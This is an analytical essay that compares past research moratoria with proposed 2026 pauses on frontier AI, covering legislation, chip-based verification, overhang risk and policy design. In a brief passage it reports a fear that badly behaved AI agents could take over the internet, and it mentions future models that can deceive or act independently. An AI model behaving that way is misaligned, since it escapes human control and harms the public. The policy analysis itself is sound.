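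Herzog and Parson used twelve cases, from nuclear testing to recombinant DNA. They considered only pauses since about the mid-20th century that were actually adopted, stopped a well-defined activity and were meant by at least some supporters to be temporary. Each also had to have attracted significant debate and enough scholarly writing to study. These requirements are sensible, but they exclude obscure pauses almost by definition.

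The researchers sorted the cases by purpose. A risk-management moratorium gives people time to assess and control a danger. A principled-conflict moratorium is a partial victory for people who think an activity is wrong however safe it becomes. A bargaining moratorium stops provocative acts while the parties negotiate, as when countries froze their territorial claims in Antarctica.

This classification adds to the table because evidence can end a dispute only if the dispute is about facts. Scientists repeatedly reported that whalers could hunt some species without risking extinction, but opponents, whose objections were largely moral, criticised the methods or raised doubts about enforcement. Cook-Deegan similarly contrasts recombinant DNA, whose hazards researchers could test, with research on human fetuses, where people disagreed about the moral status of the fetus.

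The EU's suspension of approvals for genetically modified crops, one of the twelve cases, supports the table's main pattern. In 1999 twelve EU countries, enough to block approvals, said they would suspend authorisations until the EU adopted stricter rules. The EU passed new laws in 2001 and 2003, and approvals resumed in 2004. Nobody could market a new genetically modified crop without approval, and the countries holding up approvals also had votes on the new rules. Despite the new laws, several countries went on blocking the crops in their own territory.

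Support from insiders, the people whose work a pause would stop, carries more weight in Herzog and Parson's analysis than in the table. They rate the recombinant DNA moratorium as highly effective and note how strongly scientists backed it. In the table, that moratorium is the exception among pauses called by people with no power to make rules. The 2012 influenza moratorium also had insiders' support but was much less successful, so such support seems helpful but insufficient. Herzog and Parson's list and the table both include the recombinant DNA case and the 2014 gain-of-function pause, so any agreement between them partly reflects the same evidence.

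Matthijs Maas's survey for Verfassungsblog covers technologies that people delayed or gave up for any reason. English investors, for example, neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because many people wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. A binding rule is therefore only one route to restraint, and the table doesn't cover the others.

Maas also warns that such cases are easy to miss. People forget the weapons that states abandoned, or assume in hindsight that those projects could never have worked. He presents his list as a probable undercount, not a sample for calculating a success rate.

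### How little nineteen cases can show

Eleven group-wide pauses are too few to support much statistical confidence. If the eight binding rules had been distributed among them at random, at least six would have fallen on the seven pauses with a restrictive default about 28% of the time. The pattern is still worth taking seriously because there is a plausible mechanism behind it.

The features also tend to occur together. Governments that can write rules usually also have leverage and cover more than one organisation, while companies pausing their own work have none of these features. Recoding the existing cases would not separate the features. That would require cases that combine them differently, such as an industry-wide pause with no government behind it but with a private body able to punish defectors.

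Famous cases are also over-represented. A pause that ended after two months, with no accident, hearing or law, would leave little for a researcher to find. If many such pauses exist, the true share of pauses that lead to binding rules is lower than eight in eleven.

A moratorium's outcome can look completely different depending on when it is judged, as with research on human fetuses and embryos. In 1974 Congress stopped certain research on living fetuses until a commission had made recommendations, which were due in four months. The table traces US policy on this research from 1974, using the accounts by Herzog and Parson and by Cook-Deegan.

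| Judged at the end of | What had just happened | How the case would be coded |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | The health department issued regulations and lifted the moratorium | Binding rule |
| 1980 | The board that had to approve riskier projects and research on in vitro fertilisation (IVF) lost its funding | Indefinite halt for that research |
| 1985 | Congress restricted research on living fetuses outside the womb | New moratorium or prohibition |
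| 1993 | Congress lifted its restriction | Resumption under the older regulations |
| 1996 | Congress barred federal money for research that creates or destroys human embryos | Funding ban, renewed yearly |

The scope changed between these dates, so a single code is even harder to defend. The classification of the 1985 law also depends on who is coding it. Herzog and Parson call it a prohibition, while Cook-Deegan calls it a moratorium that became a ban after Congress defunded the committee meant to study the subject. He describes some so-called moratoria as "a ban I don't want to call a ban".

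Several codes in the main table could also become outdated. For example, a new president could revoke the 2025 gain-of-function order, and Vermont's legislature could authorise police facial recognition next year.

### Whether the rules reduced harm

Binding rules can be useless or harmful, so a pause that produced one did not necessarily make anyone safer. The evidence on whether pauses improved safety is much weaker than the evidence on whether they led to binding rules.

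Herzog and Parson reported that millions of laboratory experiments with recombinant DNA had produced no hazardous incident. This is weak evidence that the rules prevented accidents, because the risks turned out to be smaller than people had feared.

In at least one case the rules led a researcher to make a less safe choice. A scientist at the University of California, San Francisco, destroyed material he had made with a biological tool that NIH had not yet certified. He repeated the work with a certified alternative that was technically inferior and less safe, according to Cook-Deegan. NIH certified the better tool that July. The delay of a few months did modest harm, but it affected safety as well as speed.

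Funding bans can also move research out of the government's view. When the federal government would not pay for IVF research, private clinics continued it. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1988 that, by withholding money, the government had lost its most direct way to influence the field. The 2026 gain-of-function ban could have the same effect if private funders replace federal ones, although institutions that receive federal life-science money will still have to report such work.

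Vague rules can also do harm. SEJ noted that even some scientists who wanted tighter regulation worried about the wording of the 2026 gain-of-function policy. If the policy holds up useful work, the resulting delays in treatment can kill people, as a laboratory accident can, but they will be harder to see.

Nobody appears to have measured whether Virginia's facial recognition statute reduced wrongful arrests. New Orleans police went beyond what the city's facial recognition ordinance allowed, so residents had less protection in practice than on paper. California's 2026 regulations for self-driving vehicles are too new to judge. Safety can also improve without a binding rule, as it did in Uber's test programme after the Tempe crash.

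In *Moratoria and Innovation in the Reproductive Sciences* (2018), Spivak, Cohen and Adashi argue that policymakers have often overreacted to new biology with short-sighted bans or pauses when they could have chosen discussion or oversight for a limited term. Their complaint applies most clearly to rules that are hard to correct. Cook-Deegan compared how countries in the 1990s treated inheritable changes to human DNA. A US committee said it would not consider proposals "at present", while Germany made such changes a crime. Researchers then proposed something lawmakers had not foreseen, a way for women with certain inherited diseases to have healthy children of their own. The US committee could revise its position after a public announcement, but Germany would have had to amend its criminal law.

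## Does the record carry over to a pause on frontier AI?

The record only partly applies to a pause on frontier AI. Past pauses give good reason to keep an activity suspended until there is a rule for it. But a country that paused its own AI developers could lose its lead over foreign rivals before the rule was ready, a problem that hardly arose with police cameras or driverless trucks.

The argument for modelling an AI pause on earlier ones has four steps.

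1. Past pauses led to binding rules when they covered a whole field, their authors could write such rules, and the activity stayed barred until they did.
2. A pause on frontier AI could have those features.
3. The features would work there as they did before.
4. So a pause on frontier AI should have them.

The best support for the first premise is that people who want to resume a paused activity have a reason to help write the rule that would allow it. But the cases are few, and public demand may have produced both the pauses and the rules. Also, none of those pauses restricted an industry as rich as AI.

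### What the 2026 proposals would stop

Much of what people called a pause in 2026 would not have stopped anything yet. Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself*, published on June 4, dealt with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. Fortune (2026) and Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) both described the company as urging an industry-wide pause. Anthropic's wording was more cautious. According to Scientific American, it wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" development. In a passage that the writer Robin Sloan quoted, the company said it expected to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* noted that developers would still have to agree on what would trigger or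 lift a pause and who would oversee it.

In July, 1,386 employees of AI companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down. According to Sloan's *Pacing consensus* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, later went further and hoped for voluntary slowdowns "until shared safety bars are established". That is a condition for ending a slowdown, but someone would still have to set the bars.

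In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) set out a three-part plan in September. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as an employee, much as some bank supervisors do. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes coordination difficult. Democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training. Axios' *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) reported that Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed the general idea within nine hours.

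In November Amodei outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full self-improvement, and pacing of the whole frontier. This regulation would be continuing, so it would have no natural end.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. The pause would last until a new federal agency was running and had set clear rules and a process for reviewing models. Individuals who broke either prohibition could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty". *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, presented the bill as a way to hold Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta to their earlier promises to stop if their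 safeguards fell behind.

The bill's definition of superintelligence could make its temporary pause permanent in practice. The definition includes any system that matches human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A court might decide that models already on sale meet that test. The permanent ban could then block most development, even if the agency wrote good rules for resuming it.

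Campaigners outside Congress and the companies have asked for more than a short stop. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* records one joint appeal. Krueger (2026), an AI researcher who founded the non-profit Evitable to educate the public about AI's risks, called for an immediate, indefinite and international moratorium in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers*. According to Constantin (2026), in *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*, the director of the Center for AI Safety wants an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs, with exceptions for narrow systems such as those that predict protein structures.

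| Proposal | What would end the restraint | Who would decide | Default if nobody acted | Who would be covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable pause, June | Not yet agreed | Not yet agreed | Development continues | Leading developers worldwide |
| Employees' statement, July | Nothing to end; it asks for tools | US government, with other countries | Development continues | Frontier developers in all countries |
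| Pacing legislation, November | No natural end | Lawmakers, with evidence from evaluators | Development continues until a law passes | Frontier companies, starting in democracies |
| Superintelligence bill: pause | An agency has rules and a review process in place | The new agency | Advanced development stays barred | Anyone in the United States |
| Superintelligence bill: ban | Repeal only | Congress | Superintelligence stays barred | Anyone in the United States; other countries by agreement |
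| Campaigners' indefinite pause | A later decision to lift it | Governments | Frontier training stays barred | All countries in the widest version |

### Whether a pause with these features could pass

The temporary pause in the superintelligence bill meets nearly all the conditions in the first premise. Congress can write a binding rule, the pause would cover every American developer, and development would stay barred until a named agency acted. But the published summary includes no deadline for the agency, so the pause could become indefinite, as Vermont's police ban has.

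Passing such a bill is much harder than designing it. Londono (2026) notes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that AI legislation must survive the veto of a president whose administration prefers light regulation. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Even Amodei's milder proposals have met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic", Terry (2026) reported on December 1 in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

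Krueger thinks the politics have changed. In November's midterm elections, 40 of 41 ballot measures on data centres went against the industry, and Krueger cites polls in which most Americans support a pause on AI development. The ballot measures are weak evidence of support for a pause, because someone can vote against a data centre over electricity bills and have no opinion about training runs. The polls are more direct evidence, but that support may not last, since California's camera ban was easier to support in 2019 than to renew in 2022.

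Private investors pay for most frontier AI, so a president could not easily bypass Congress by attaching conditions to grants, as the White House did for gain-of-function research. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, a response to the 2023 open letter, found no federal or state body with clear authority to order a halt. It predicted an immediate court challenge even if Congress passed a moratorium, partly because the First Amendment may protect a company's use of lawfully obtained data for training.

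The second premise is true of what Congress could write, but doubtful as a forecast of what it will pass. The proposals with the widest industry support allow development by default, the arrangement that did worst in earlier cases. Supporters of a restrictive law would have to win a vote to change that default, and development would remain allowed until they did.

### How long a country could stop alone

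American companies could not easily keep their lead through a long national pause. Axios found no sign of a similar shift in China. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, argued that slowing down would let adversaries catch up. Amodei accepts part of this argument, writing that democracies can slow down only as far as the American lead over China allows.

He estimates that lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. If American developers stopped completely and Chinese developers kept their present speed, the lead would disappear in that time. If the Americans continued at half speed, it would last twice as long, one to two years. This assumes that Chinese progress does not depend on American progress, so the lead may last longer if Chinese companies learn a lot from American models.

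Governments have usually needed longer than that to write national rules. The rules for recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research took about 15 to 38 months from the start of each pause. Cambridge and Virginia were quicker, but neither had to write a national policy. On this record, a complete American halt would probably use up the lead before an agency finished writing the rules.

That weakens the case for the first premise, because a restrictive default puts pressure on companies only if they expect it to last. If they expect Congress to lift a pause as soon as Chinese models catch up, they can wait instead of negotiating.

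International agreement would remove much of the problem. Some claim that the United States and China could never trust each other, but the blog Continuations points out that the United States and the Soviet Union built a system for verifying limits on nuclear weapons without trusting each other. Rivals can agree to inspections, though inspections do not always work, since North Korea built nuclear weapons despite them. As Amodei notes, the White House has agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. This is a first step, but it does not limit AI training.

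Lawmakers could also shorten the halt by preparing the rules before it starts. None of the earlier gain-of-function drafters did this, but nothing about AI prevents it. Much of the technical work described in *Pacing the Frontier* could go ahead while companies continue to train models.

### Checking that training has stopped

The pauses on biological research relied heavily on people reporting their own work, and a biologist can hide a small experiment in an ordinary laboratory. Brookings argued that a halt to AI training would have the same weakness because data and computing power, unlike uranium and centrifuges, are easy to obtain and have many lawful uses. It thought violations would be nearly impossible to detect without a whistleblower.

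This objection is stronger for small models than for frontier ones, because the largest training runs need very large numbers of specialised chips that few factories can make. Krueger and a team of 26 researchers therefore propose a "hardwired" pause, in which manufacturers would stop making chips that can train models and instead make chips that can only run approved ones. A stolen or smuggled chip of that kind would be useless for building a better model.

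The team estimates that governments could locate and control more than 99.9% of existing AI chips. If the world had 20 million such chips, up to 20,000 might stay hidden, enough for a substantial training run if one group held them all. That group would still have far fewer resources than the largest companies, and it would struggle to replace its chips as they failed. Cheating would therefore still be possible under the proposal, but it would be slower and on a smaller scale.

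Max Hodak, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink, said on a panel with Hendrycks that enforcing a training ban would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". The two men seem to disagree partly because they have different pauses in mind. Inspectors could monitor the biggest training runs by visiting large data centres and tracking chip sales, without reading anyone's messages. But Hodak's objection gets stronger the longer a pause lasts, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power. A computing threshold that catches only a few companies this year would have to fall later to catch models of the same strength, and inspectors would eventually have to watch universities and small firms.

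A short pause on very large training runs therefore looks easier to verify than police compliance with facial recognition rules, which failed even within single cities. An indefinite worldwide ban would be harder to verify than anything in the earlier cases.

### Money, speed and a small number of developers

Karpf writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic sees a potential market of $30 trillion. As long as development is allowed by default, companies have a strong incentive to spend some of that expected revenue on efforts to block rules. Hendrycks says he used to favour narrow technical rules but turned to "a more blunt intervention" after companies had blocked them for years.

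If development were barred, the same companies would need a rule and would lobby for one. They might also lobby to repeal the pause, or for a rule that favored them over smaller competitors. Sacks raised that last suspicion in September, when he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government and said that if they didn't, it would reveal a bid for "regulatory capture". Karpf has a similar worry for different reasons. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives produce a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the leader of that race decide its speed.

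Capture is a bigger worry for the rule that ends a pause than for the pause itself. An AI agency could hear from the companies' specialists and then write its own recommendations, as Cambridge's review board did. But it would need people who could follow much more technical evidence about systems that change every few months.

The speed of AI progress favours a restrictive default in one respect. In September, Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents as badly behaved as those in the Hugging Face break-in, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. If danger is that close, a pause that stays in force while a slow agency works is worth more than one that expires at a deadline. But rapid progress also means that an AI agency would need a quick procedure for revising its rules, which NIH's first Guidelines lacked. Without one, it would soon be enforcing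 rules for models that nobody used.

In June, Amodei proposed regulating frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft, with technical testing. Congress would make passing a test mandatory, and the agency could change the test without new legislation. The California DMV's permits for self-driving vehicles work in a broadly similar way.

The small number of leading developers is the difference that most favours a pause. The four leaders who endorsed pacing in September run companies that account for much of the frontier outside China. An agency could put evaluators in all of these companies, which no one could have done with every police department or biology laboratory. A negotiation would also have few parties. The four leaders' shared support might help, since scientists' support helped the 1974 pause, but they have endorsed slower development, not a halt.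 Axios doubted that they agreed on what "slow" means.

### Would progress rebound when the pause ended?

Some people who worry about AI's risks still oppose a temporary pause because they expect progress to speed up sharply afterwards. AI improves through better methods and more computing power. If a pause stops companies from training new models while chip makers keep improving their products, the computing power available for training will keep growing, and companies can use all of it at once when the pause ends. These opponents call the stored-up potential an "overhang".

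Suppose the computing power a company can afford doubles every year. Without a pause, its largest model might double in scale each year, and researchers could study each one before the next arrived. After a three-year pause, the first new model could be eight times as large as the last one before it, and researchers would have had no models of intermediate size to study.

For *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, the research group AI Impacts examined several hundred graphs, drawn from 135 entries in a database of technology costs and production and 21 case studies of sudden technical progress. The group looked for steady growth, then a stop caused by something external, then rapid growth back to the old trend as developers took advantage of better inputs.

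The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry, and did not resume in earnest until 1963, when a jet-powered car first set the record. Engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft in the meantime. Two years of very fast gains followed, but they did not quite reach the pre-war trend. AI Impacts also found stops followed by rapid growth in fibre-optic cables and particle accelerators, but those stops came from technical limits that new designs overcame. It found no obvious rebound in alcohol after Prohibition, but also no cost data that could settle the matter.

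AI Impacts concluded that progress after an AI pause would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate. Its search supports a weaker conclusion. Outside forces rarely stop a technology and then release it completely, so the graphs contained few real tests. Finding one partial rebound among very few candidates is weaker evidence that rebounds are rare than finding one among several hundred would be.

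The group offered three reasons to expect no rebound, and they apply unevenly to AI in 2026.

One claim is that governments rarely lift a temporary ban completely. AI Impacts cites the recombinant DNA pause, which was followed by rules, though the group wrongly describes the pause as a ban on all such experiments. But California's temporary ban on facial recognition in police body cameras ended completely.

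Second, a ban can drive away investors and talented staff who were drawn by excitement about a new field. That probably mattered more when AI companies depended on promises of future revenue. Karpf notes that Anthropic has now had two profitable quarters, and customers would keep paying for existing models during a pause.

The third reason is that AI developers buy so many advanced chips that a pause would slow chip development too. The size of this effect depends heavily on how the pause is designed. Hendrycks would let companies keep selling access to their models, which would keep demand for chips high and leave more computing power available when training resumed. Krueger's plan would stop production of the chips needed for training, so much less computing power would be available then.

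Better methods could accumulate during a pause, as well as chips. Amodei attributes the recent acceleration mainly to AI's growing ability to help build its successors. A ban on new training runs would stop that ability from growing, but researchers could still use today's models to invent better methods, then apply them all as soon as the pause ended.

A rebound would be worst if the pause ended with no rule in place. A rule that capped how much larger each new model could be, or required a wait between models, would spread the progress stored up during the pause over a longer period. People who fear a rebound therefore have much more reason to support a pause that ends only when a rule takes effect than a fixed six-month stop.

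### Should a pause have these features?

The fourth step also assumes that a binding rule would be worth the pause's drawbacks. People who oppose any pause deny this. Brookings expected a halt to delay better drugs, education and legal help, and thought the United States could reduce AI's risks more effectively by staying ahead. Amodei adds that giving up the lead could let authoritarian states get powerful AI first. If they are right about foreign rivals, making a national halt hard to lift would make it more dangerous.

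Their case is strong against an open-ended halt in one country but much weaker against a short one that leaves companies with most of their lead. The companies lost little ground during their own pauses in 2026. Amodei also gives a reason to think extra time is more useful now than in 2023. Models were then too weak to deceive or act independently, so studying them for signs of danger was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. With today's models, researchers could put a delay to good use. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* likewise treats restraint as one of several things that safe development needs, alongside progress on safety and better evaluation of risks.

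Others think a temporary pause concedes too much. They argue that if nobody can build superintelligence safely, a pause should not be designed to help companies resume under a rule, and Vermont's indefinite ban is the better model. Sanders and Casar take this view of superintelligence but not of all advanced AI. However, a permanent ban needs the same inspectors for much longer, and a later Congress could repeal it, much as New Orleans relaxed its police ban.

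Congress could reduce the risk on both sides by setting a moderate default rule that takes effect if an agency misses its deadline. Development would resume, but only for companies that passed outside tests, kept evaluators on their premises and waited a set time between models. Campaigners for an indefinite halt wouldn't get one, but people worried about China would know how long the pause could last. Drafters have been late in every comparable case, so Congress would have to write this interim rule into the law that started the pause.
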